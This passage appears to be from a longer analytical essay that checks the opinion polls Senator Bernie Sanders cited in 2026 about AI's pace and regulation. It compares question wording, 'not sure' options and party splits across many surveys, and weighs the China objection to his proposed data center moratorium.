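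Five days later, the Quinnipiac University Poll published its March survey on AI. Sanders used the results almost at once in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, an article for The Wall Street Journal that begins with five of them. The article appeared on Thursday, April 2, according to ScheerPost's *Sanders Declares AI a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* (2026).

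One of the five was the 70% who expect fewer job opportunities, which Sanders reported accurately. The table compares the other four with the poll.

| Sanders's article | What Quinnipiac asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 55% think AI will do more harm than good | AI's effect on "your day-to-day life" | 55% more harm, 34% more good |
| Only 5% think the people leading AI development represent their interests | Whether those leaders represent the respondent's interests | 5% yes, 47% no, 46% don't know enough to say |
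| 74% think the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | Whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI | 74% no, 13% yes |
| 65% oppose new data centers in their community | Building an AI data center in the respondent's community | 65% oppose, 24% support |

Sanders's numbers are all correct, but his omissions are a problem. The survey's margin of error was 3.3 points, including the effect of weighting, so even the 55% is probably a true majority.

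The 55% figure is about daily life, but Sanders presented it as a view of AI in general. Quinnipiac asked the same question about education, where 64% expected more harm than good, and health care, where the public was split, 45% to 43%. Leaving out "daily life" didn't necessarily help Sanders. People are gloomier about the country than about themselves, so a question about society as a whole might have produced a higher number.

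The 5% figure is more misleading. Nearly half of respondents said they didn't know enough to judge, but a reader will naturally assume that the other 95% feel unrepresented. Sanders could have written that people who had an opinion said "do not represent" by about nine to one. He could also have mentioned that distrust was higher among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 64% of whom chose "do not represent".

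Sanders's summary is fair on regulation. Concern was widespread and growing, with the result up from 69% a year earlier. But respondents unhappy with "the government" could have meant the president, federal agencies or perhaps the states.

The data center result doesn't directly show support for Sanders's bill, because people can oppose a data center nearby without wanting to stop construction everywhere. Quinnipiac offered opponents three possible reasons, and slowing down AI wasn't one of them. Electricity costs were chosen by 72%, water use by 64% and noise by 41%. A family worried about its electric bill might not object to a data center two states away.

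### What the argument needs

The rest of the April article makes the argument that Sanders condensed into a few lines in May. He wrote that the public is deeply worried about AI and wants more regulation, but Congress hasn't taken "any meaningful action." He said the reason "isn't complicated": the AI industry had spent more than $185 million to make sure the government does nothing. He concluded that Congress must act, starting with the moratorium.

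Polls can support only the claim about what the public wants, and the evidence for that claim is good. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law, though the word "meaningful" is open to some argument, because in 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

Sanders's claim that industry money caused Congress's inaction is harder to establish. The industry did spend the money, but members of Congress also disagreed about what the rules should be, and most voters had other priorities. The industry didn't always get its way, either. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, as the Senate HELP Committee minority staff noted. In December, Sanders called industry money "one of the reasons" Congress was failing to respond, but by April he presented it as the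 only reason.

Even if all three factual claims are true, they show what Congress ought to do only if legislators should follow the public on this issue, which is a claim about values. Political theorists call a representative who votes as constituents wish a delegate, and one who relies on their own judgment a trustee. At Stanford, Sanders argued as a trustee, saying that the public had "not a clue" and that leaders therefore had to warn it and slow things down. Six weeks later he argued more like a delegate, writing that Americans "understand that AI and robotics will transform our world" and that Congress was ignoring them.

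The two positions are partly compatible. People can misjudge how fast a technology is moving and still be entitled to decide whether they want safety rules or a share of the profits, but they are less reliable judges of whether a 20-megawatt threshold is sensible.

Sanders uses the claim about money to answer the objection that Congress may have good reasons to wait. A senator might think early rules would be badly drafted or would give China an advantage. Unless donors are the only reason for the delay, Sanders has to answer those arguments, however many voters agree with him.

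In the May post, Sanders reduced the public's views to three percentages and the role of money to the phrase "not just the billionaires pushing it." He also asked for less than he had before. He called on Congress to regulate AI, a demand that even someone who wants both safety tests and a new data center could support.

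## The 70% figure and its path to the post, May 2026

Sanders's 70% figure is easier to check than his other two because it likely comes from the Economist/YouGov poll of May 9–11, and YouGov published both the questions and the results.

### What YouGov asked

Economist/YouGov (2026) asked, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" The only choices were that it was moving too fast, at the right pace or too slowly, and 71% chose "too fast." YouGov didn't offer "not sure" on this question, although it did on many others in the same poll, including one about optimism toward AI.

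The weights of the 1,549 respondents ranged from 0.052 to 6.612, so the person with the highest weight counted about 127 times as much as the person with the lowest, though the published margin of error already allows for this. Of the 1,953 people who started the survey, YouGov removed 343 for quitting, rushing or failing quality checks. That left 1,610, which is 61 more than the final sample, and YouGov doesn't explain the difference in its note on method. If YouGov had counted all 61 and none had said "too fast," the result would still have been about 68%.

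YouGov reports that 77% of Democrats, 69% of independents and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. The nine-point gap between the parties is barely larger than the roughly eight points that chance could produce between groups of this size. The Republican figure is arguably the most useful in the poll for a senator trying to persuade a Republican Congress, but neither BeInCrypto's account of the post nor its quotations from it mention party.

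Age made more difference. Among adults under 30, 64% said AI was moving too fast and 33% said the pace was about right, while 79% of those 65 and older said it was moving too fast. But young adults were more worried about work, with 60% somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depend on, compared with 51% of all adults. So fear of losing a job can't be the only reason people think AI is moving too fast, and many retired people evidently have some other reason.

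YouGov asked two more questions about AI besides the one about family jobs. In one, 51% were pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, 25% were optimistic and 24% weren't sure. In the other, 64% thought it unlikely that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone, and 8% thought it very likely.

None of the poll's published questions was about regulating AI. One of the two questions YouGov withheld may have been, but nobody could have cited its results. The poll did ask whether gun control laws should be more or less strict, and 57% said more strict. A similar question about AI would have produced the kind of evidence Sanders needed. YouGov also asked respondents to pick their most important issue from a list of 15 that didn't include AI. Inflation came first, with 31%.

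### From 71% to "polls show that 70%"

The figure seems to have reached Sanders from YouGov through two news outlets. The table shows how each outlet presented it, along with two other figures that appeared beside it.

| Outlet and date | AI moving too fast | Negative views of AI | Young people hopeful about AI | Source given for the pace figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, May 17 | "over 70%" | "just over 50%" | 18% | Economist/YouGov poll |
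| Semafor, May 18 | 70% | "over 50%" | 18% | "Polls" |
| BeInCrypto on Sanders's post, about May 20 | 70% | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Semafor and Gallup surveys" |

The link between YouGov and Axios is documented, because Axios names the poll and gives the same figures as YouGov for both Democrats and Republicans.

The overlap between the Axios and Semafor items strongly suggests a link. Both cite the same three figures, which come from separate surveys. Axios took the 18% from a Gallup survey of people aged 14 to 29 and the share with negative views from other YouGov polling, where it had risen from 34% three years earlier. Dozens of AI polls were available that spring, so the two outlets are unlikely to have picked the same three within a day of each other by chance. Both items also mention the Florida real estate executive whom graduates booed for praising AI. Semafor may have worked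 from Axios's article, or both may have used an earlier one.

Only BeInCrypto connects Sanders to Semafor. The 70% figure is weak evidence for the connection, since Semafor used it and someone copying from YouGov's own article would probably have written 71%. But Sanders's staff could also have rounded the 71% themselves. They could have found it in YouGov's article or in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), which reported it on May 14, three days before Axios.

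TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* put YouGov's 71% next to a claim that 51% found AI's progress faster than expected. YouGov published no such question in that poll. The Quinnipiac University Poll had reported in March that a "slight majority" found the pace faster than they expected, so TechRadar may have combined figures from two pollsters. Finding AI's progress faster than expected is also different from finding it too fast, since people can welcome progress that surprises them.

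### Whether the rounding matters

The rounding from 71% to 70% doesn't matter. One point is well within the margin of error, and rounding down made Sanders's case look slightly weaker.

The missing source matters more because Semafor's readers couldn't look up the poll, as Axios's readers could, and see that it didn't let respondents say "not sure." Sanders's readers would have been looking for a Semafor survey that didn't exist. Semafor also wrote "polls," which suggested that several pollsters had arrived at 70%. On the pace of AI, the number came from one poll, and other pollsters got lower results.

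### Other polls on the pace of AI

At least seven other polls in 2026 measured whether Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Five have full results to compare with YouGov's.

Blue Rose Research used almost the same wording as YouGov did in May but included "not sure" among the answers. It published the result in its March slides, though the interviews appear to date from late January. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports results from February, based on a sample of 5,119 adults according to AInauten's *Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Sanders couldn't have used Pew's figure in his May post because the report containing it, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), came out on June 17.

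Three weeks after its first poll, Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 adult citizens, "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" Respondents could also choose "about the right pace" or "don't know."

The other two pollsters asked specifically about the United States. In January, Fox News (2026) asked registered voters about the "use" of AI in the country, which is a somewhat different subject. A voter could dislike bank chatbots without having any opinion on how fast laboratories improve their models. In late September, the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked how fast AI technology was developing in the country. Labow (2026) reports the results, which come from a probability-based panel, in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

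| Poll and interview dates | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, apparently January 22–25 | 8,559 people from online panels | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% |
| Fox News, January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | 59% | 33% | 6% | About 2% |
| Pew Research Center, February 17–23 | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov, May 9–11 | 1,549 adult citizens | 71% | 27% | 2% | Not offered |
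| Economist/YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 1,604 adult citizens | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | About 1% |

*Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) gives the exact Fox News figures. The 27% for AP-NORC comes from *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press story by Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders (2026). The "no view" figures for both polls come from subtracting the other answers from 100%.

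In all six polls, a majority said AI was moving "too fast" and very few people wanted it to go faster, which supported Sanders's general point. But the poll he seems to have relied on had the highest result, six points above the next highest. He probably chose it because it was new and had been in the news all week, not because its result was the highest.

The two polls with the most "too slow" answers, Fox News at 6% and AP-NORC at 8%, are also the two that mentioned the United States. Mentioning the country may have made some respondents think about competition with China, but two polls aren't enough to be confident of that.

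AP-NORC also found a much wider gap between the parties than YouGov had, with 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans saying "too fast." The pollsters' methods may explain part of the difference. Opinion may also have become more partisan over the summer, as President Trump argued publicly against slowing AI down. Although 54% is still a majority, a Republican senator could ignore it much more easily than 68%.

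### What the "not sure" option explains

Much of the variation between these polls comes from how they handled people without an opinion. To see how much, one can leave those people out and recalculate:

share among people with a view = too fast / (100 − no view)

This is about 74% (65 / 88) for YouGov's second poll, 75% (63 / 84) for Pew, and 67% (57 / 85) for Blue Rose. YouGov's first poll stays at 71% because everyone had to choose.

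The adjustment narrows the range of the four results from 57–71% to 67–75%, and YouGov's May result drops from highest to second lowest. Blue Rose is the best comparison because its wording was so close to YouGov's. The gap between the two shrinks from 14 points to 4, so the missing "not sure" option probably accounts for most of the original gap. The remaining 4 points could be chance, a difference between the panels or a real change in opinion between January and May.

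In the second poll, which offered a "don't know" option, 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans said "too quickly," according to YouGov. The figure for independents was 10 points lower than in early May, the biggest fall of the three. But only 19% of independents said the pace was about right, so about a fifth had no opinion. Among independents who chose either "too quickly" or "about right," 76% chose "too quickly." Their figure fell because many of them didn't know and the early May poll hadn't let them say so, not because they had become less concerned about AI.

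Leaving out undecided people treats them as if they would have answered like everyone else. YouGov's two polls suggest they wouldn't have. In the first poll, which had no "don't know" option, "too fast" was six points higher than in the second, "about right" was five points higher and "too slow" was one point higher. If nothing else differed between the polls, undecided people who had to choose would have split almost evenly, while people with opinions favored "too fast" by three to one. This is only a rough indication, because the wording and the preceding question also differed (in the second poll, YouGov had just asked whether AI thinks better or worse than humans). But it fits common sense, since people who haven't thought much about AI have less reason to be alarmed by its speed.

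The unadjusted figures suit Sanders's purpose better because he was making a claim about what Americans think, and that includes Americans with no opinion. The three polls that let people say they had no opinion found 57%, 63% and 65%. If he had written "about six in ten", almost any pollster's results would have supported him.

The "not sure" option can't fully explain why the polls differ. Fox News and AP-NORC recorded almost nobody without a view, yet their results, 59% and 64%, are well below YouGov's 71%. Among people with a view, Fox News's figure is 60%, compared with Blue Rose's 67%. A change in opinion over time can't account for that gap, because Fox News interviewed people on almost the same days as Blue Rose apparently did. Fox News's figure may be lower because it asked about the "use" of AI, interviewed about three-quarters of its sample by phone, or included only registered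 voters.

### Politico's 44%

The lowest result is the 44% from the Politico poll that BeInCrypto mentioned. Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) calls it a plurality but doesn't give the exact question or the shares for the other answers. The polling firm Public First interviewed 2,035 adults from April 11 to 14 and put the margin of error at 2.2 points, according to *Most Americans Distrust Crypto, AI Ahead of PAC-Heavy Midterms*.

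YouGov's result four weeks later was 27 points higher than Politico's 44%. A typical share of undecided respondents would explain only part of that gap. If 16% of Politico's respondents had no view, as in Pew's poll, the share saying "too quickly" among the rest would be 44 / 84, or 52%. That share would match Blue Rose's 67% only if about 34% of Politico's sample had no view, and Pew's 75% only if 41% did.

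Political imbalance in the sample is an unlikely cause. *Most Americans Distrust Crypto, AI Ahead of PAC-Heavy Midterms* describes weighting by age, race, gender, geography and education but not by past votes, so the sample might have contained too many supporters of one party. But 49% of Harris voters and 46% of Trump voters said "too quickly," so changing the balance between them would hardly change the total.

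Both figures are above the overall 44%, so the share among everyone else must have been lower. If Politico's sample had the same mix of voters and nonvoters as YouGov's in May, only about 38% of the people who voted for neither Harris nor Trump said "too quickly." Most of that group didn't vote at all. Nonvoters tend to follow the news less and to choose "don't know" or a neutral answer when they can.

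Two other results suggest that Politico's polls make it easier to give such answers. In the same April poll, nearly half of respondents thought AI was likely to eliminate more jobs than it creates, while YouGov and Quinnipiac had found 63% and 70% expecting fewer jobs. Whatever lowered the pace figure seems to have lowered the jobs figure too. In an earlier Politico poll that Draeger also cites, 37% supported building a data center in their area, 28% opposed it and 35% did neither. When YouGov asked a similar question in its second poll, 60% were opposed and only 16% were unsure.

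If 35% of the April respondents had also taken no side on the pace of AI, the 44% would be 68% of those who did take a side, almost the same as Blue Rose's figure. That would explain the discrepancy, but the 35% comes from a different question in a different poll. Public First's full results would show whether the explanation is right.

In September, Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported for Semafor that half of voters in a new poll of 1,502 registered voters said AI was moving too fast, close to what Politico found among people who had voted for Harris or Trump. The poll was for a new organization that Alex Bores launched after losing a race for Congress in New York, in which he was a leading target of the AI industry. His group had no reason to want a low number, so the result is hard to dismiss as spin. A collapse in concern since May is very unlikely, because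 AP-NORC found 64% later in September, but someone who followed the issue only through Semafor could infer one from its reports of 70% in May and half in September.

### What "too fast" does not say about government

Sanders moved directly from people's views on AI's speed to what Congress should do about it. But people who say AI is moving "too fast" can want quite different things. One person might want the government to stop companies from training bigger models, another might want schools and retraining programs to catch up, and a third might just want fewer AI features on their phone.

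Even Blue Rose seems to have read too much into the answer. The summary at the front of its slides reports that 57% of Americans feel the world is moving too fast for them to keep up. The only matching 57% in the slides is the share who said AI was moving too fast, and that question was not about the world in general or whether people could keep up.

Politico's poll is direct evidence that opinions on AI's speed and on rules for it are separate. About two-thirds of respondents wanted lawmakers either to impose strict regulations on the AI industry or to set broad principles for it, but only 44% said AI was developing too quickly. At least a fifth must therefore have wanted some kind of rules without thinking AI was moving too fast, so the question about pace could understate support for regulation.

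The 70% figure could also overstate support for government regulation, because some people who want AI to slow down don't look to the government for that. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% said businesses should get AI right even if that meant slower progress (The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025)). In the January Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. A voter with that view might welcome a slowdown but doubt that Congress could produce one.

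Fox News found that 59% of voters thought AI was moving too quickly and, on a separate question, that 63% lacked confidence in federal regulation. Draeger's claim that voters "overwhelmingly" think AI is moving too fast for the government to regulate it properly goes beyond these results. As few as 22% of voters could have held both opinions, and the results don't show that anyone who did saw one as the reason for the other.

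An earlier Fox News survey, from December 2025, offers less support for Sanders's demand. Eight in ten voters favored a careful approach to developing AI, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But when asked who should oversee the technology, only 24% chose Congress, compared with 28% for the tech industry, 26% for state governments and 11% for the president. Voters seem to have had to pick one overseer, and many who chose the states would presumably accept a federal law too. Even so, support for caution can be much broader than support for action by Congress.

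Some pollsters combine slowing AI development and regulating it in a single answer. Public Citizen cites an October 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, in which 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. Respondents who wanted only slower development or only heavy regulation could have chosen that answer, so the 73% can't be used to measure support for either one alone.

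In YouGov's second poll, 65% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, but only 22% agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. At least 43% therefore said "too quickly" without agreeing with that claim, which suggests that extinction isn't the main worry. Worry about the economy doesn't explain all of the "too quickly" answers either. Since 41% expected AI's effects on the economy to be mostly or entirely negative, at least 24% said "too quickly" without expecting that.

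In the same poll, 60% opposed a new data center in their own community, and 48% thought building new ones was bad for the country. The second figure is more relevant to the national data center moratorium that Sanders had proposed in March, and it is 17 points below the share who said AI was advancing too quickly. Treating that larger share as support for the moratorium would mean counting many people who didn't think new data centers were bad for the country.

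Quinnipiac's 74%, which Sanders had already used in his April article, suited his demand better than the 70% figure because it was higher and was about regulation itself.

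## How the post was received, May and June 2026

Sanders's post seems to have attracted little press coverage. BeInCrypto published the main report, Digital Today rewrote it, and a cryptocurrency news aggregator carried a summary of it. Far more people probably saw the post than read about it, because Sanders has millions of followers on X.

BeInCrypto and Digital Today both attributed a survey to Semafor, and neither mentioned Blue Rose Research, the probable source of the 77% figure. Neither quoted anyone responding to the post. To show opposition, BeInCrypto used remarks about the data center moratorium that two Democratic senators, John Fetterman and Mark Warner, had made eight weeks earlier. It did not date the remarks, so readers could easily have mistaken them for responses to the post.

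Digital Today made the confusion worse by presenting the same remarks as a sign that Democrats were divided over "how strong regulation should be." It said the concern was that excessive regulation would weaken the United States against China, which neither senator had said.

### What Fetterman and Warner rejected

Fetterman, of Pennsylvania, posted his comment on X on March 25, the day Sanders introduced the moratorium bill (Latin Times). He attached a screenshot of a headline about the bill and wrote that the country could adopt "appropriate guardrails" without handing China the win on AI. He concluded, "A moratorium is China First" (Fox News).

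Warner, a Virginia senator and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, spoke the same day at a conference. According to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026), an interviewer asked him about a moratorium to ease the transition to AI. Warner said it "would be idiocy" and "simply means China is going to move quicker." But he also complained that the defense secretary alone might decide whether the government could use AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that fire without human involvement. He wanted those to be policy decisions.

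Four months later Warner proposed his own rules. *Warner unveils AI legislative package targeting data centers* (Belmore, 2026) describes federal minimum standards for data centers, mandatory safety tests for AI models before release and a fund for displaced workers. Sanders's post asked Congress to regulate AI, and Warner was closer to him on that demand than the coverage implied.

At the end of August, Fetterman endorsed President Trump's defense of data centers and admitted that nothing was "more damaging to a Democrat" than siding with Trump and data centers (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *John Fetterman backs Donald Trump on data centers* (2026)). He evidently knew that many of his party's voters disagreed with him, but he didn't change his position. That is a problem for Sanders's method, which assumes that legislators who see the polls will feel pressure to follow them.

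### Musk and Tan

Elon Musk's best-known attack on Sanders over AI came even earlier, on December 17, 2025, the day after Sanders first called for a moratorium. An X user wrote that colonizing space might be easier than dismantling bureaucracy. Musk replied that "takers like Bernie" would eventually follow the makers but were cowards who would wait until it was safe. Sanders answered that he lacked a sense of adventure if the adventure would put tens of millions of people out of work (Benzinga's *Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk Exchange Sharp Words* (2025)). Neither man mentioned China or public opinion.

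Musk's next recorded comment, apparently from May 2026, was "hmm." He was replying to Garry Tan, head of the startup investor Y Combinator, who had criticized the moratorium bill as a threat to America's lead in AI. Antara's *Elon Musk’s One-Word Response Ignites Fight Over US AI Data Center Ban* treats the reply as part of a growing divide over AI, but Musk didn't explain it. He has a financial interest in the outcome because his company xAI needs data centers.

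Tan's post was more substantial. He wrote that local politicians had filed more than 300 bills, that half of the data centers planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation, and that each data center brings billions to local economies. If his numbers are right, Sanders's bill can't be the main cause of the delays and cancellations, since it had been in a Senate committee since March. Local resistance on that scale would also support Sanders's claim that the public is ahead of Congress, although many local opponents are worried about their electricity costs rather than AI.

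### The China objection

Warner made the most serious argument against a moratorium, which is that it would slow American companies while Chinese companies could keep building and might take the lead.

The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* argues that China would not match an American slowdown, and that the leading country will set the rules for AI because international standards follow power. On this view, a country that wants AI to be safe must first take the lead in developing it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made much the same point when he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

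How much damage a halt would do depends partly on the size of the American lead. An opinion article in Townhall (2026) warned that China would invest $70 billion in new data centers in 2026. At a public discussion in April, Sanders said that four American companies were expected to spend almost $700 billion on theirs. If the two figures are comparable, the four companies would outspend China by about ten to one, and a halt of a few months would hardly matter. But Sanders's moratorium has no end date, and a long one could erase any lead. The bill's ban on exporting AI hardware would also slow China, but only to the extent that China depends on American technology.

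The objection is much weaker against the demand in Sanders's post. Testing a model before release takes far less time than recovering from a year without construction, and some rules would barely affect the race with China. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns against uncontrolled AI, made this point about chatbots that may harm children, saying that keeping them legal because of China "makes absolutely no sense" (Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026)).

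### Sanders's answer on China

Sanders had answered the China objection several times before his May post. When a reporter raised it at the launch of the moratorium bill, he said that "in a sane world" American and Chinese leaders would sit down together to avoid creating a technology that could destroy humanity.

On April 29 Sanders held a discussion at the Capitol with Tegmark, another AI researcher and two Chinese experts, who joined remotely. Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen criticized him for including the Chinese experts. He replied that if Trump could sit down with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, scientists could meet too, and that competition did not rule out cooperation on safety (Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026)). The Washington Post's editorial board called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy.

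On May 11, about a week before his post, Sanders described what he wanted from that week's talks between Trump and Xi. He wanted scientists from both countries to share technical information and agree on "redlines" for dangerous AI behavior, and both governments to make sure AI models were safe and work toward a treaty banning superintelligence. He compared this with the nuclear arms talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*).

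The strength of this reply depends on how dangerous AI is. If nobody can control a superintelligence, neither country gains by building one first, and both have a selfish reason to stop. If the main danger is that a rival will have better weapons and a stronger economy, being first matters a lot. Sanders and his critics disagree mostly about how dangerous AI is, and opinion polls can't settle that.

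Even if Sanders is right about the danger, his reply is a better argument for a treaty than for his bill. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that both countries would destroy missiles and let inspectors check, and the United States had not stopped deploying its own first. The moratorium would bind only the United States. Sanders could argue that stopping first would show good faith, but it might also give away something American negotiators could trade. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI and tries to interest conservatives in AI safety, said the government must talk to China "from a position of strength."

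Sanders's supporters and critics could both cite his Chinese guests. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a transcript in which Zeng Yi, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing, says, like Sanders, that nobody has a practical way to keep a superintelligence safe. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, proposes "safe zones" for cooperation despite the rivalry between the two countries. But Xue also describes Chinese policy as balancing safety with innovation, through frequently updated rules, voluntary commitments from companies and few heavy penalties. Nothing he describes resembles a halt, so his account gives little reason to think that China would copy an American one.

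Some supporters of the industry went further and suggested that Chinese propaganda was behind Americans' opposition to data centers. Experts interviewed for *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) found it far-fetched that China was meaningfully driving the backlash. Samm Sacks, who studies US-China technology relations, thought Chinese state media was "riding that wave" rather than starting it.

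In August, Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported more activity, describing a network of automated accounts on X whose posts included cartoons of data center operators getting rich at the public's expense. Such posts show that somebody tried to influence Americans, but they don't show that many people changed their minds.

### What polls find when China comes up

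Sanders's 97% probably came from a Gallup survey that also contains the best-known number for the other side, the 79% of adults who said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries (Vigers and Lall). Since 80% would keep safety rules even if that slowed development, at least 59% of adults must have held both views. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had more reason to welcome the 79% than the 80%, given its mission.

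The 79% doesn't show how strongly people feel. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* gave 3,488 adults a wider range of answers. Only 43% said American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, while 34% said somewhat and 22% said not too or not at all. Republicans (54%) chose the top two answers more often than Democrats (34%), and adults 65 and older (56%) chose them far more often than those under 30 (26%). Pew ran the survey as part of its own research.

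RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports more hawkish views. RAND, a research institute, used its own income and donations to survey 2,000 Americans in spring 2025. Asked to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10, 72% gave it at least a 6, and 37% gave it a 10. RAND interpreted this as a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest America must win. But a 6 is only one point above the midpoint, and respondents could rate leadership highly without giving up anything for it.

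Polls that make people choose between stricter AI rules and America's lead over China are more relevant to Warner's argument. Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democrats and progressive groups, asked 2,702 registered voters about this trade-off on April 3–7, 2026, about six weeks before Sanders's post. Swartz, the firm's head of product, reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. Republicans were less keen, but more of them favored regulation than opposed it. Swartz names no outside client for the survey.

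The same firm had found in March 2025 that a majority also wanted to maintain America's lead in AI and slow China's progress. So voters do share Fetterman and Warner's concern about the race, but for most people it doesn't seem to outweigh safety when the two conflict.

An older poll got a similar result with a less balanced question. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious path for AI, surveyed 1,040 Americans in June 2024. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first (TIME). The question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone whose priority was beating China could reasonably have chosen it. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) quotes the wording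 and presents the result as a rejection of the China argument, but doesn't mention this problem.

In another question from the 2024 poll, 50% of respondents wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Another 23% wanted it to build such a system as fast as possible to outpace China. This question is the closest in these polls to Sanders's proposed treaty, but it describes the United States using its lead to impose limits, whereas Sanders wanted the United States and China to agree on them.

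When Gallup asked how the United States should develop AI, 42% of respondents chose working with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, 19% chose working with a smaller group of its closest allies, and 14% chose working alone. None of those options included China, so Sanders's answer to the China objection has much less polling behind it than his call for rules.

### Rules or a halt

The second objection to Sanders is that people who want rules for AI may not want to stop building data centers. His post didn't mention the moratorium on construction, but that was his main AI bill before Congress, so the objection affects how he could use the public support he claimed.

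Four groups with quite different interests have polled registered voters about data centers. In *Do Americans Believe Banning Data Centers Will Lower Electricity Prices?*, Becker and Sagatelova (2026) report a survey for their employer, the centrist Democratic think tank Third Way, and name Sanders as a supporter of a ban. *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (Axios, 2026) covers a poll by Milltown Partners, a public affairs firm that advises leading AI labs. The energy and climate news site Heatmap had its own poll. *Data Center National Polling* (2026) comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation.

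| Poll and dates | Sample | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Way, February 27–March 3 | 1,000 | Whether a temporary ban would lower electricity prices | 48% said yes |
| Milltown Partners, May 10–20 | 6,872 | Support for a moratorium on new data centers | 49% support, 16% oppose, 27% neither, 8% don't know |
| Heatmap, May 15–28 | 4,118 | Support for a nationwide halt | Democrats 66% to 19%, independents 58% to 21%, Republicans 55% to 28% |
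| ARI, July 17–19 | 2,202 | Choice between clear rules and a moratorium | 57% rules, 23% moratorium, 9% neither, 12% not sure |

Becker and Sagatelova claim that support for a national moratorium doesn't extend far beyond Washington. The results they report don't show that, because they concern whether a ban would lower prices. A ban ranked 15th of 17 ideas for doing so, while 61% thought that making technology companies pay for their electricity would help. Voters could easily think a ban is a poor way to cut bills and still want one for other reasons.

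The two May polls found broad support for a halt. Milltown's result is especially hard to dismiss because its clients need data centers. Opinion had also been moving in Sanders's favor. Change Research (2026) found that support for building data centers nationwide had fallen from 65% in March 2025 to about 36% in April 2026, with 53% opposed.

These opinions may not be very firm, though. In polls that overlapped by several days, Milltown found that 34% of respondents would oppose a data center near their home, while Heatmap found that more than 70% would. Even among Milltown's respondents who took a side, fewer than half were opposed. The full wording of the questions might explain the gap, but no politician should rely heavily on either number.

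Of the four polls, only ARI's offered rules as an alternative to a halt, and support for the moratorium dropped to 23%. If opinion had changed little since Milltown's May poll, more than half of the moratorium's supporters would have switched to rules. But the wording favored rules. In the full wording published by ARI (2026), the rules would bring transparency, community input, public benefit funding and protection from higher electric bills "while allowing responsible data centers to be built." The other option was simply to halt construction of all new data centers.

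A second question suggests that the wording was only part of the explanation. ARI described a data center that disclosed its electricity use, paid for the electrical infrastructure it required and went through a public review. Under those conditions, 58% would let it go ahead and 24% would still stop it. So about a quarter of voters seem to want a halt even when they could have strict local rules.

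Some on the left also opposed the halt. Holly Jean Buck, a professor at the University at Buffalo and former Energy Department official, argued against a national ban in the socialist magazine Jacobin. The title of her interview with the energy site Heatmap, *Is the Left Making a ‘Massive Strategic Blunder’ on Data Centers?*, suggests how strongly she felt.

Sanders's allies answered that the halt was a way to get rules. At the bill's launch, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that once companies provided their own energy, invested in infrastructure and stopped taking advantage of the public, "then we can continue to develop" AI. When she introduced the House version in June, her office called it a "temporary prohibition." ARI's choice between rules and a moratorium therefore doesn't quite match the bill, which would use a moratorium to force the adoption of rules. Around the end of April, Sanders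 had told reporters that he thought pressure was necessary because he didn't believe Congress was prepared to deal with AI.

That is a reasonable answer for voters who would accept a halt but prefer rules. But many of them would probably want construction to resume much sooner than the bill allows. The conditions that won over most of ARI's respondents were about electricity costs and local consent, while Sanders's bill also sets conditions on AI safety and jobs.

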